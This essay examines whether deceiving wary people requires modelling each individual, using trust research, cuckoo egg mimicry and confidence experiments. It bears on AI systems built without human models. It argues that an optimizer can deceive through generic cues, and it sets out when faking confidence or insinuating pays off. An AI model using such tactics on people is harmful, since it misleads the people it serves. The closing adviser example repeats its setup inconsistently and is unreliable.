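# How generic signs of trustworthiness can defeat wary people without any model of the individual

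## How people decide what to believe, and why deceiving them seems to require knowing them

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks by which people decide whether to believe what others tell them. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people, who are sometimes mistaken and sometimes lying. People who believed everything they heard would soon come to harm, but they would learn very little if they believed nothing. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) draws on philosophy, linguistics and psychology to argue that humans have a suite of such checks. Its evolutionary argument starts from the fact that speakers often stand to gain by misleading their audience. People still listen to each other, which suggests that they can adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

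People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust each other a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone is watching everyone else a little, mostly without noticing it. Listeners do something similar with two kinds of check. In a source check, they ask whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. In a content check, they ask whether the message fits what they already believe.

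These checks raise the question of how much a deceiver has to know about the people being deceived. One answer is that getting past a wary person's defences takes knowledge of what that person believes and suspects. Another is that the same performance will work on most people, because they rely heavily on signs of reliability that nearly everyone reads the same way, such as confidence, fluent language and apparent expertise. The question matters to the case that the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant have made for building advanced AI without human models (learned models of human preferences, approval or behaviour). If a system can mislead people without modelling any one of them, leaving such models out may remove less of the danger than it seems to.

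### Checks on the speaker

A reliable informant must have genuine information and intend to share it. Both conditions vary with the topic, the audience and the occasion. Someone may know a great deal about Japanese prints and still be a poor guide when she is selling one. Ideally, a listener would judge afresh how far to trust each speaker on each subject. Sperber and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of mental effort. People sometimes make the effort, but they also commonly rely on a general impression that someone is competent, kind or honest.

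Such impressions form very quickly. In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) showed participants photographs of unfamiliar faces, either for 100 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and asked them to judge one trait in each of five experiments. Judgments of trustworthiness made after 100 milliseconds correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. The correlation was 0.69 for attractiveness, which viewers can see directly in a face, and 0.52 for both competence and aggressiveness. These correlations show how quickly people settle on an impression, but not whether the people who looked trustworthy were honest.

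Sperber and colleagues review a large literature and find that people are bad at detecting lies from non-verbal behaviour. Training does not help much, and people struggle even when the liars are three-year-olds. A listener therefore learns little from a speaker not looking shifty, because most liars do not look shifty either.

Researchers disagree about whether source checks have much effect on what people believe. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people believe whatever they hear and only afterwards, if they have attention to spare, reject some of it. In one experiment they taught participants supposed facts about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended later to remember false statements as true. Sperber and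 colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is, so they didn't bother to be vigilant. When other experimenters used statements whose falsity had consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer believed them automatically.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian was not persuaded. His *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust* (2012) sets Gilbert's studies aside and relies on deception research, which shows that most people judge most messages to be honest whether or not they are. He argues that how often listeners end up with true beliefs depends on how many of the messages they hear are honest and how well they can tell which ones are. Listeners who are good at detecting lies can manage even among liars, but those who are bad at it do well only where most people tell the truth. He thinks the latter is the ordinary human situation.

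He also doubts that knowing the speaker often helps. Listeners frequently know nothing about the person talking to them, and past honesty is a poor guide to present honesty. Many lies never come to light. Even when one does, listeners may have forgotten where they got the belief, and so keep it.

If Michaelian is right, deceiving people is easy and requires hardly any knowledge. The question of what a deceiver must know arises only if Sperber and colleagues are at least partly right that listeners put up some resistance. We can assume they are, because deceiving resistant listeners is the harder and more interesting case.

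### Checks on the message

A listener can judge a few messages without checking the speaker. A logical proof is believable no matter who presents it, and a person who says aloud that he is mute is unbelievable however honest he looks. Most messages fall between these extremes, and the listener has to compare them with what he already believes.

Nobody can compare a remark with everything he believes. Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners use a shortcut. To understand a remark, a listener has to recall some related beliefs, and in doing so he may notice that the remark contradicts one of them. This check takes almost no extra effort because he has to recall those beliefs anyway. But he may still accept a claim that another of his beliefs would refute, if that belief doesn't come to mind at the time.

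How a listener responds to a claim that contradicts his own view depends on how much he trusts the speaker and how firmly he holds that view. He ignores a drunk in the street who reports a white elephant round the corner. If he has guessed from Gil's looks that Gil is in his early twenties, he drops the guess when Gil says he is 29. The choice is harder when he trusts the speaker and is also confident in his own view. If he believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom he trusts, tells him that Gil is 22, which is too young to have finished medical training, he must either give up his belief about Gil's job or think Lucy less reliable.

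So the two checks are not independent. A speaker whom listeners consider an authority can change beliefs they hold loosely, and only their firmer beliefs will keep them from accepting the speaker's claims.

### The argument that a deceiver must know the target

Sperber and colleagues adapt a conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice to show how a speaker can get past a content check. Andy remarks to Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. Instead, she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and if he hasn't, he will probably take her word for them. He can then see for himself that a girlfriend in New York would explain them. Barbara has persuaded him with a premise he already accepts or is ready to accept.

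In the original example Barbara is sincere. If she instead knew that Steve goes to New York to see his dentist, the same sentence would work just as well and still be true. Andy's habit of testing claims against his own beliefs would then help her mislead him.

Her success appears to depend on what she knows about Andy. She knows that he doubts the girlfriend, that he would believe her about the visits, and (in the dishonest version) that he has never heard about the dentist. The general argument runs like this:

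1. A wary listener accepts a claim only if it passes his checks on the speaker and on the message.
2. To check the message, he compares it with those of his own beliefs that come to mind as he interprets it.
3. These beliefs, and the suspicions that go with them, differ from one person to the next.
4. A false claim therefore passes only if it fits this listener's beliefs, or comes with premises that he in particular will accept.
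5. A speaker who does not know what he believes can meet that condition only by luck.
6. So anyone who reliably deceives wary listeners must have an individual model of each one, that is, a representation of what that particular person knows, believes or suspects.

If this argument is sound, a source with no models of individuals might occasionally convince somebody of something false, but it could not reliably deceive people who were on their guard.

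The argument looks weak in two places. It mentions checks on the speaker at the start, but from the second premise onwards it considers only the message. It also relies heavily on the claim that people's beliefs differ. They do, but the argument needs people to differ in the beliefs they use to check a claim.

### The argument that common signs are enough

The rival argument starts from the neglected check on the speaker. It relies on generic cues, which are observable signs of reliability that most people in a population interpret similarly.

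1. Listeners check speakers largely by generic cues, because working out how far to trust each speaker on each topic costs too much effort.
2. A speaker who passes that check can often get a listener to give up a belief that he holds only loosely.
3. Many of the beliefs that a listener uses to check the message are beliefs he shares with most people around him.
4. Anyone who can see how many people accept which messages can learn which cues and which shared beliefs work, without learning anything about who accepted what.
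5. So a source can deceive many wary people without an individual model of any of them.

Sperber and colleagues' paper contains most of the material for this argument, though they do not make it themselves. On the first premise, they describe how societies produce cues for strangers to read. Institutions examine doctors, accountants and professors and give them labels, such as "PhD", that the public can rely on without being able to judge the work behind them. Reputations spread in a similar way, often through people with no direct knowledge of the person concerned, and listeners tend to accept them for lack of anything better. A confident manner is another such cue, as experiments with witnesses and advisers have found. Relying on these cues is reasonable, since most certified doctors, for example, know some medicine. But a label, genuine or forged, looks the same to everyone.

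The conversation about Steve supports the third premise better than it supports the earlier argument. Andy's remark is worth making only because people in his circle share assumptions about what to expect of a bachelor, as Sperber and colleagues note. Barbara's answer works because of another common assumption, that a man who keeps travelling to the same city may be seeing someone there. Very little of what she uses is specific to Andy. He has just told her about his doubt, and her premise works whether or not he had noticed the visits. Someone who had never met him, but who knew how people like him tend to reason, could have chosen the same sentence.

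The fourth premise is an empirical claim that the theory of vigilance doesn't settle, but an example shows how it could be true. Suppose a dishonest fundraiser sends one version of a begging letter to 10,000 addresses and a second version to another 10,000. She keeps whichever brings in more money, makes a small change to it, and repeats the test. After enough rounds she has a letter that persuades many wary readers, though she still couldn't say what any one of them believes. A process that keeps the variants that score best is called an optimizer, whether the selection is done by a person, natural selection, or machine-learning training.

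The rival argument does not show that such a source could deceive everyone. Some people have private checks, meaning tests that depend on information or habits that differ from person to person. If Andy drove Steve to the dentist in New York last week, no remark about the visits will convince Andy that Steve has a girlfriend, however well it works on others. The two arguments therefore disagree about how much of ordinary vigilance is private in this way. They also fit different kinds of deceiver. Barbara has to convince only Andy, so one conflicting fact he remembers can ruin her plan, while the fundraiser can fail to convince nineteen readers out of twenty and still do well.

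### Three degrees of knowledge

The question of whether a deceiver "knows" the target conflates several situations, which differ in what the deceiver represents.

At one end, a source may have no model of its audience at all. Sperber and colleagues note that rumours change as people pass them on, without the tellers noticing. If people are more inclined to repeat the versions they find easy to believe, a rumour will become more believable over time, even though no teller ever thought about what makes a rumour believable.

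A source with a population-level model represents how people in general respond, but nothing about any individual. The fundraiser has such a model once she notices that letters with a doctor's signature bring in more money and starts putting one on everything she sends. She can then expect a new letter to the same public to work before she tests it, which blind trial and error would not allow.

Finally, an individual model is a source's representation of a particular person's beliefs or suspicions. Barbara's model of Andy lets her foresee an objection that only he would raise, and either avoid the subject or prepare an answer.

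The argument that a deceiver must know the target concerns only models of individuals. Even if a deceiver needs to know something about people in general, the argument's supporters still have to show why the deceiver must know something about this particular person. The line between having no model and having a population-level model is harder to draw, particularly for a machine trained on people's responses, because the training might or might not leave a representation of those people inside it.

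### When a cue is worth reading

Generic cues can mislead only people who have some reason to rely on them, so it matters when a cue carries information. The game theorist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta worked out a condition, which Beckert (2005) explains in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*. A person's honesty or good nature is hidden, and others can see only signs of it. A sign of such a quality is safe from mimicry by people who lack it only if showing the sign is feasible for those who have the quality but not for opportunists. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's work on hiring. An employer can learn something from a diploma only as long as good workers find it easier to earn than bad workers do.

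Gambetta and another sociologist, Heather Hamill, applied the theory to taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who have to decide whether a stranger is a real passenger or a robber posing as one. Möllering (2006), reviewing their book *Streetwise*, reports that drivers preferred older people to younger, women to men, people who telephoned to those who hailed a cab in the street, and calm people to agitated ones. They relied more on several signs together than on any one. A robber who wants a lift therefore needs to know what drivers in that city look for, but doesn't need to know the individual driver.

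Some preferences would be harder for a robber to exploit. Catholic drivers in Belfast preferred Catholic passengers, and Protestant drivers preferred Protestants, so he would have to know at least which community the driver came from. Drivers also preferred people they had carried before, which is a private check because it depends on each driver's own memory.

Möllering objects that the signs described in the book sort passengers only imperfectly, as Gambetta and Hamill admit, and that drivers often speak of gut feeling. He wanted the book to explain how drivers manage to trust anyone on such inconclusive evidence. An imperfect sign is still useful, and some invented numbers illustrate how useful it is and how it stops being useful.

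Take 1,000 sources, half of them honest and half dishonest, so that a listener with no other information should give each an even chance of being honest. Suppose that 90% of the honest ones show a certain cue, say a fluent and assured manner, and that 30% of the dishonest ones manage it too. Then 450 honest and 150 dishonest sources show the cue, and the chance that a source showing it is honest is

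450 / (450 + 150) = 75%.

Now suppose that all the dishonest sources learn to copy the cue as well as the honest show it, so that 90% of each group do. The chance falls to

450 / (450 + 450) = 50%,

which is where the listener started. The cue has become worthless, and he would do as well to toss a coin. At no point in this story did a dishonest source need to find out anything about the listener, except that he, like everybody else, pays attention to the cue.

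A listener who notices the change will stop relying on the cue, but one who does not will go on giving 75% trust to sources that deserve 50%, and the number of dishonest sources that get past him will triple. He may not notice for some time, especially if most of the people he deals with are honest, as Michaelian thinks they are. If 900 of the 1,000 sources are honest, those that show the cue deserve 96% trust before the copying and 90% after it. The number of dishonest sources that get past him also triples in this case, from 30 to 90, but his experience barely changes.

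A cue can be worse than worthless if dishonest people display it more often than honest people do. Beckert cites the economist Partha Dasgupta for the possibility that dishonest people invest more in the signs of trustworthiness than honest people, who may not see the need. If honest and dishonest sources were equally common, and 60% of the honest ones and 90% of the dishonest ones sounded assured, a source that sounded assured would have a 40% chance of being honest. Anyone who still took assurance as a sign of honesty would be wrong more often than right.

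Mimicry need not become universal, because people who care about being deceived can start to check more carefully. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) treats this as a game in which the amount of mimicry and the effort people put into detecting it depend on each other. In equilibrium, the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences. Mimicry can therefore stay rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide, where passing as a member of another group may save a person's life. However, the result requires detection that is at least moderately accurate. A listener who can judge a speaker only by demeanour cannot detect mimics that well, so greater suspicion would do little to keep them away.

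## Cuckoo eggs, a mimicry produced without a mind

The common cuckoo never raises its own young. The female lays each egg in another bird's nest, and the owners of the nest hatch it and feed the chick. Biologists call birds that breed this way brood parasites, and the birds they exploit hosts. A host that is fooled often raises the parasite's chick instead of its own. Many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong, and many brood parasites lay eggs that are hard to tell from the host's.

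A host bird's check is much simpler than a human listener's vigilance, since she only compares an egg with what she expects her own eggs to look like. The check still stops many eggs, and cuckoos get past it without knowing anything about the host. A cuckoo does not choose the colour of her eggs, and nothing in the process that produced that colour represents a host or what a host expects.

### How selection makes a matching egg

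Cuckoos' eggs vary in colour and markings, and a daughter tends to lay eggs like her mother's. If hosts throw out the eggs that look least like their own, a cuckoo whose eggs happen to look a little more like the host's will leave more daughters. The daughters' eggs vary in turn, and hosts again throw out the poorest matches. After many generations, most cuckoo eggs resemble the host's.

Host birds remove some foreign eggs and keep others, and biologists can test which by placing eggs in their nests. The zoologists Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke did this with model eggs. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports the same kind of test, run in 1985–86, 1997 and 2012 on reed warblers, which are small marsh birds. The models were made of resin and acrylic paint and matched a real cuckoo egg in size and weight. One design was pale green with heavy green spots, like a reed warbler's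 own eggs. Two others, one plain pale blue and one pale grey with brown specks, imitated the eggs of cuckoos that use other hosts. Each pair of warblers got one model while they were laying. The matching model was a control, since birds reacting to the disturbance rather than the egg's appearance would reject it too. The warblers were more likely to accept the matching design.

*Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports rejection rates from a different population, where experimenters gave each nest a real egg, either an unpainted one from another nest of the same species or one painted plain brown or blue. Reed warblers rejected 3.6% of the unpainted eggs (28 nests) and 61.8% of the painted ones (204 nests). Great reed warblers, a larger relative, rejected 13.6% of the unpainted eggs (44 nests) and 92.9% of the painted ones (70 nests).

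Differences of this size could change a cuckoo population quickly. Imagine a population of cuckoos that all use reed warblers, in which one female in a hundred lays matching eggs and the rest lay plain ones. Reed warblers keep 96.4% of the first kind and 38.2% of the second. If daughters lay as their mothers did and nothing else differs between the two groups, the ratio of matching to plain layers grows each generation by a factor of

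96.4 / 38.2 ≈ 2.5.

About half of the females would lay matching eggs after five generations, and about 99% after ten. With great reed warblers the factor is about 12, so most females would lay matching eggs after two generations. Real mimicry takes much longer because it builds up through many small improvements, but the hosts sort the eggs in the same way at each step.

If mimicry evolves because hosts reject eggs that look wrong, stricter hosts should have cuckoos that lay closer copies. Common cuckoos belong to several races, each specialising in a particular host. The more often a host rejects model eggs that don't match its own, the more closely its cuckoos' eggs resemble its own, as a bird would see them. A rival explanation is that a cuckoo that finds another cuckoo's egg in a nest might remove it if it stands out, which would favour matching eggs even if hosts accepted every egg.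 Davies (1999) reviewed this idea in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* and judged the evidence for it weak.

Where hosts accept poor matches, a cuckoo gains nothing by laying a closer match. On Taiwan, plain prinias (small warblers) rejected only 4.8% of white model eggs, while those on the mainland rejected 63.6%. Brood parasitism has eased on Taiwan, and throwing out eggs has its own risks, so a host that faces little danger may do better to accept the eggs in its nest. *Model eggs fail to detect egg recognition in host populations* reports that the island birds could still recognise foreign eggs when tested with real eggs of other species, an ability the white models had not revealed. A low rejection rate in a model-egg experiment may therefore be due to the models as much as to the birds.

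### When every female lays her own kind of egg

Reed warblers' eggs look much alike from one nest to the next, so a cuckoo egg that passes in one nest will probably pass in others. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African relative of the plain prinia, is a harder target. Each female lays eggs of one colour and pattern, which biologists call her egg signature, and these signatures differ greatly between females. The prinia's parasite is the cuckoo finch, and the two species may have been evolving against each other for up to 20 million years, according to the University of Cambridge. Cuckoo finch eggs also vary a great deal, but a cuckoo finch does not pick out nests whose eggs look like hers, so whether her egg matches is largely a matter of luck.

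Spottiswoode and Stevens (2010), in *Visual modeling shows that avian host parents use multiple visual cues*, tested what prinias in southern Zambia notice about foreign eggs. They replaced one egg in a prinia's clutch with an egg from another prinia's nest and checked whether it was still there three days later, using each female only once. The prinias rejected 63 of the 125 foreign eggs. They were more likely to reject an egg the more it differed from the rest of the clutch in colour and in the size and spread of its markings, but these features explained only about a quarter of the variation in what the birds did. The prinias also ignored the fine scribbles that appear on prinia eggs and never on cuckoo finch eggs, even though these would seem to be the best clue.

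In a second paper, *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011) used these results to predict how likely prinias would be to reject real cuckoo finch eggs. They paired prinia and cuckoo finch eggs at random 999 times and estimated the chance of rejection for each pair. The average was 49%, but the estimates ran from 5% to almost 100%, because an egg that is nearly safe in one nest may be almost certain to be rejected in another.

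More recent work suggests that prinias do somewhat better than that. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 157 prinia nests in 2022 and 2023 and predicted that prinias would accept 34.7% of real cuckoo finch eggs and reject about 65%. The predicted acceptance rate for the zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, was only 15.2%.

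Zitting cisticolas do well because each bird's eggs belong to one of six distinct types, whereas prinia eggs vary continuously. The types differ in background colour and in the size and darkness of the markings. In the experiments the birds threw out 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and kept 35 of 38 of the same type. If a host rejects every egg of another type, and there are *n* equally common types, she accepts the egg of a parasite that lays at random with probability 1/*n*. With six types that is about 17%, close to the 15.2% that Dixit and colleagues predicted. The host need not be good at telling similar eggs apart, and she can be strict with little of the usual risk of throwing out her own eggs by mistake.

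The fork-tailed drongo, a host of the African cuckoo, provides the strongest evidence that individual signatures protect against even very good copies. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) found that the cuckoo's eggs cover the whole range of drongo eggs and match them almost perfectly on average. A statistical classifier using colour and pattern assigned only 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs to the right species, compared with 50% by guessing.

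Lund and colleagues then put foreign drongo eggs into 114 drongo nests, and the drongos rejected 76 of them, even though the researchers had chosen similar eggs where they could. From these results they predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of real cuckoo eggs. To see how much signatures contributed, they repeated the calculation as if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, and the predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9%. The exact figures are uncertain, since the researchers had only 28 independent cuckoo eggs and their model explained less than a third of the variation in the drongos' decisions. The gap between the two rates is more reliable, because both predictions use the same cuckoos and the same model of the drongos' behaviour.

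### Shared checks and private checks

Reed warblers and drongos differ in whether their checks on eggs are shared or private. A check is shared when whatever passes it with one member of a population will pass it with nearly all of them. An egg that one reed warbler accepts is likely to fool the next, so selection on cuckoos can converge on a single design. A drongo's check is private because it depends on the look of her own eggs, and no single design can match every drongo's eggs.

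Checks can be private even if every bird uses the same method. All drongos seem to compare an egg with their own and throw it out if it differs too much, but each uses its own eggs as the standard. The same contrast shows up when experimenters give birds an unaltered egg from another nest of their own species, which is about as good a copy as any parasite could produce. Reed warblers rejected 3.6% of such eggs, prinias about half, and drongos two thirds. Researchers chose the eggs differently across the experiments, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the rate for reed warblers is far lower than the other two.

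Variety in a host's eggs can also make up for being bad at spotting foreign ones. Prinias' eggs vary more from female to female than those of red-faced cisticolas, another host of the cuckoo finch, but prinias are worse at noticing small differences. Spottiswoode and Stevens estimated that the two species reject their parasites' eggs about equally often, 49% of the time for prinias and 52% for red-faced cisticolas. An individual prinia benefits from laying eggs unlike her neighbours', even if she is no better than they are at noticing differences.

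Generic mimicry thus succeeds against shared checks and mostly fails against private ones, at least in any given nest. Lund and colleagues assume that an African cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year. If drongos rejected 93.7% of them, about 1.3 would remain, and because most drongo nests fail for other reasons, the cuckoo would raise about one chick every four years. The researchers estimate that a common cuckoo that laid 20 eggs would raise more than five chicks a year. The African cuckoo is still fairly common, however. It gets by on the few hosts whose eggs happen to match its own, much as the fundraiser can fail with nineteen readers out of twenty and still succeed.

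Prinias also share a check that they apply to the visitor rather than the egg. For *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, researchers placed a model bird near a prinia's nest and added a foreign egg. The prinias rejected 58% of the eggs after seeing a model of a female cuckoo finch and 63% after seeing a female bishop, a harmless bird that looks very similar. After seeing a male bishop, which does not look like a cuckoo finch, they rejected only 39%. They evidently cannot tell the parasite from the female bishop, so they are suspicious of both. The samples were small, with 16 to 18 pairs in each group, but the result suggests that when a cue no longer separates the honest from the dishonest, a target can cope by being suspicious of everyone who shows it, though it may then reject more of what is genuine.

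### What does not carry over to people

A host bird can judge an egg only by its appearance and by what she has seen near the nest. People can also question a stranger, ask for evidence, and take time to consider whether the story is consistent. Questions let them go beyond the checks everyone uses, because someone who looks trustworthy may still be unable to answer a question that only this listener would think to ask.

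People can also describe a deception to others, whereas a drongo cannot tell other drongos what a cuckoo's egg looks like. Someone who has fallen for a fraud can warn thousands of people, and a newspaper or regulator can tell the public what to look for. This makes human defences quicker to adapt but also more alike. Everyone who reads the same warning will look for the same signs, so a deceiver who learns what it says has only one set of signs to avoid.

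People's beliefs and drongos' eggs also vary for different reasons. Under pressure from parasitism, drongo females have evolved eggs that differ from one another in just the features that a cuckoo must copy. People's beliefs differ because their lives do, so a person may be as hard to fool about her own family as a drongo is about its eggs, but as easy to fool about medicine as a reed warbler is about its own.

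Finally, natural selection changes cuckoo eggs only from one generation to the next, which gives hosts time to evolve defences. An optimizer working on people may get results within days and can change its message many times before anyone notices a pattern.

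## Confident witnesses and advisers

People can remember who misled them and trust that source less next time. A source's confidence is the easiest generic cue to use in studying how far this protects them, because psychologists can change how sure a fictional adviser sounds while keeping the advice the same, and so measure the effect of confidence alone.

Listeners have some reason to pay attention to confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confident people are often more accurate, although earlier studies disagree about how strong the link is and some find none.

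### A preference for the surer adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. They showed college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of 24 invented stocks would rise. The advisers always agreed on the direction, and both were right on 18 of the 24 stocks. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stocks he gave a 65% chance of rising did rise about 65% of the time. The other made the same forecasts 15 points more extreme, giving 80% where the first gave 65%. After each forecast, the students learned what the stock had done.

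Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the work. They also thought he knew more. In the last of the three experiments, his confidence affected how many correct forecasts they believed he had made, though the two advisers' records were identical.

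The students may have had a better reason than the heuristic. Whenever both advisers were right, the surer one had given the number closer to what happened. Anyone comparing them stock by stock would therefore have preferred him 18 times and the calibrated adviser only six. A fairer score also counts how badly each forecast missed. Suppose for simplicity that the calibrated adviser said 75% every time and the other said 90%, and that each forecast costs the adviser the square of its distance from the outcome. The average penalties are

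calibrated: (18 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.75²) / 24 ≈ 0.19

overconfident: (18 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.90²) / 24 = 0.21.

The overconfident adviser does worse because his six mistakes are so large, but a student would have to keep a tally like this one to notice.

Confidence can also persuade without a confident voice or face. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, pairs of people worked on problems together, some by text and some in person, and confidence had a similar effect either way. People with strong evidence suggested an answer first almost three times as often as people with weak evidence, so going first was informative. But whoever went first was more likely to persuade the other, even when their evidence was weak.

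Listeners interpret confidence differently. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation leaves little room for doubt. Price and Stone had found a hint of the opposite, with a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser among students who enjoy effortful thinking. Enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits, so both results may hold. To impress both types of listener, a source would have to adjust its tone to each type, but it would not need to know anything else about the individual.

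### What a known error costs

A confident speaker risks losing credibility if listeners learn that he was wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues asked college students to judge the witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, the students at first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible. In a later paper, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explained that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts, and then rely on that match.

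In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) adapted the car accident for two online experiments, in which both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger but only one was sure. In the first experiment, with 108 participants, 63% initially believed the confident witness over the other. That fell to 22% when they learned that both witnesses had identified the wrong man. It returned to 63% when they learned that the real passenger was the man's identical twin and also a friend of the driver, which made the mistake understandable. The confident witness's credibility on a six-point scale fell from 4.38 to 2.67, then recovered to 4.07.

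In the second experiment, 109 participants judged two witnesses who had both identified the right man, and 74% believed the confident one. Camera footage then showed that the passenger had had his back turned, so neither witness could have seen his face. After that, only 49% believed the confident witness, and his credibility fell from 4.79 to 3.43, below the unconfident witness's 3.94. Participants penalised his unfounded confidence even though he was right. They could do so because the experimenters told them what was true and what the witnesses had been able to see, which listeners seldom know.

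*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) explains why listeners hold confident speakers to a higher standard. A speaker who sounds sure commits herself to the message by accepting a penalty, either direct or to her reputation, if it proves unreliable. Her willingness to take that risk gives others a reason to believe her. In three of the paper's four experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident sender and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident sender. When the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident sender more.

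Two of the experiments also compared confidence with competence. Participants followed both confident and competent senders, but confident senders lost more trust when their advice proved bad. A deceiver may therefore do better to look competent than to sound certain.

He can also reduce his commitment through how he expresses himself. Pozzi and Mazzarella note that listeners hold speakers less strictly to confidence shown by posture or gesture, which are vaguer than words, and that a speaker who only insinuates something can later deny having meant it. In the conversation about Steve, Barbara never says that he has a girlfriend. If Andy finds out about the dentist, she can truthfully say that she only mentioned some trips to New York.

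### When checking is impossible or costs something

Sah and colleagues studied how people respond to advisers when they cannot easily learn whether the advice was right. Their participants, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They then received an estimate from an adviser and could revise their own. They were told that the adviser had seen a full-length picture. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. The confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their estimates and the hesitant ones 30% sure. Some advisers of each type were right about five photographs in a row, and the others were wrong about all five.

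In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each photograph. They rated confident advisers as more credible than hesitant ones when the advice was accurate (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), but less credible when it was inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). The advisers' confidence had no reliable effect on how far participants moved their estimates. Participants moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's figure and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's.

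The second study varied the feedback its 377 participants received. Those who received none moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to them, since they had no way of knowing.

Another group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, when a photograph could earn at most two. They bought it only 22% of the time. Over five photographs, they bought feedback an average of 1.58 times with a hesitant adviser but only 0.63 times with a confident one, so they were less likely to catch a confident adviser than a hesitant one who was just as wrong. They also moved 77% of the way towards confident advisers, against 54% towards hesitant ones. This difference came from participants who never bought feedback, who moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% towards hesitant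 ones. Those who did buy it moved about as far towards either, but they may have been warier to begin with, since they chose to buy.

These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, whose students saw every outcome and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had less reason to pay attention, since they made no forecasts and apparently had no money at stake. The advisers also differed by only 15 points, compared with 65 in the weight-guessing study, so the students may not have noticed that one was overconfident. If so, a source that slightly exaggerates its confidence can keep the benefit for some time, even with an attentive audience.

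### The conditions for faking confidence

The experiments suggest a rule for when it pays to sound surer than one is. Let *g* be what a speaker gains when a listener accepts a claim because of its confident delivery, and *L* what he loses when she blames him for a mistake. He suffers the loss only if the claim is wrong (probability *e*), the listener finds out (probability *s*) and she traces the mistake to him (probability *t*). Confidence then pays whenever

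*g* > *e* × *s* × *t* × *L*.

Suppose sounding sure wins an adviser two clients, and a mistake traced to him loses him ten. A well-informed adviser is wrong one time in ten, and a bluffer half the time. If clients discover and trace every mistake, the expected loss is one client for the informed adviser and five for the bluffer. Only the informed adviser then gains by sounding sure, which meets Bacharach and Gambetta's condition for a trustworthy sign. If clients discover only one mistake in five, the expected losses fall to 0.2 and 1. Both advisers now gain by sounding sure, so clients can no longer tell them apart by their confidence.

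The same thing happens if *t* or *L* is close to zero. A speaker can therefore fake confidence safely if listeners do not see his errors, cannot trace them to him, or do not penalize him for them for long. None of these quantities depends on what a particular listener believes.

Errors often go unnoticed in ordinary life. Sah and colleagues contrast weather forecasters, whose record anyone can check, with political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are too vague, too conditional or too long-term to test. To hold an error against a speaker, listeners must also know who made the claim. Sperber and colleagues mention that vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on the alarm calls of an individual that has repeatedly called without cause. The monkeys could not do this if they could not tell callers apart. Even then, a speaker's loss of credibility does not last if they will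 never meet the listener again, have an excuse as good as the identical twin, or can start again under another name.

A confident witness can mislead a jury without anyone lying. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might once have shown a witness a line-up of only suspects. The witness hesitantly picks one, the officer tells her it was clearly the right choice, and she is much surer the next time anyone asks. At the trial, the jury sees an honest witness identify the wrong person with great confidence. The jurors have no past identifications to judge her by, and they may never learn that she was mistaken.

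An example shows how much feedback matters. Suppose two advisers make the same ten claims, seven of which are true. The calibrated adviser says she is certain of five, all of them true, and is guessing on the other five, two of which are true. The overconfident adviser says he is certain of all ten.

Suppose one adviser says he is certain of only some of his claims, five in all, and those five are true. Another says he is certain of all ten of his, and three are false. A client who acts on whatever an adviser calls certain, and gets no feedback on which claims were true, will act on three false claims from the second adviser and none from the first. The second adviser will also seem to know more, because he was sure every time.

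With feedback on every claim, the client finds that the calibrated adviser was right all five times they claimed to be certain, and the overconfident adviser seven times out of ten. If she needs to be 90% sure before acting, she will keep acting on the first adviser's claims of certainty and ignore the second's.

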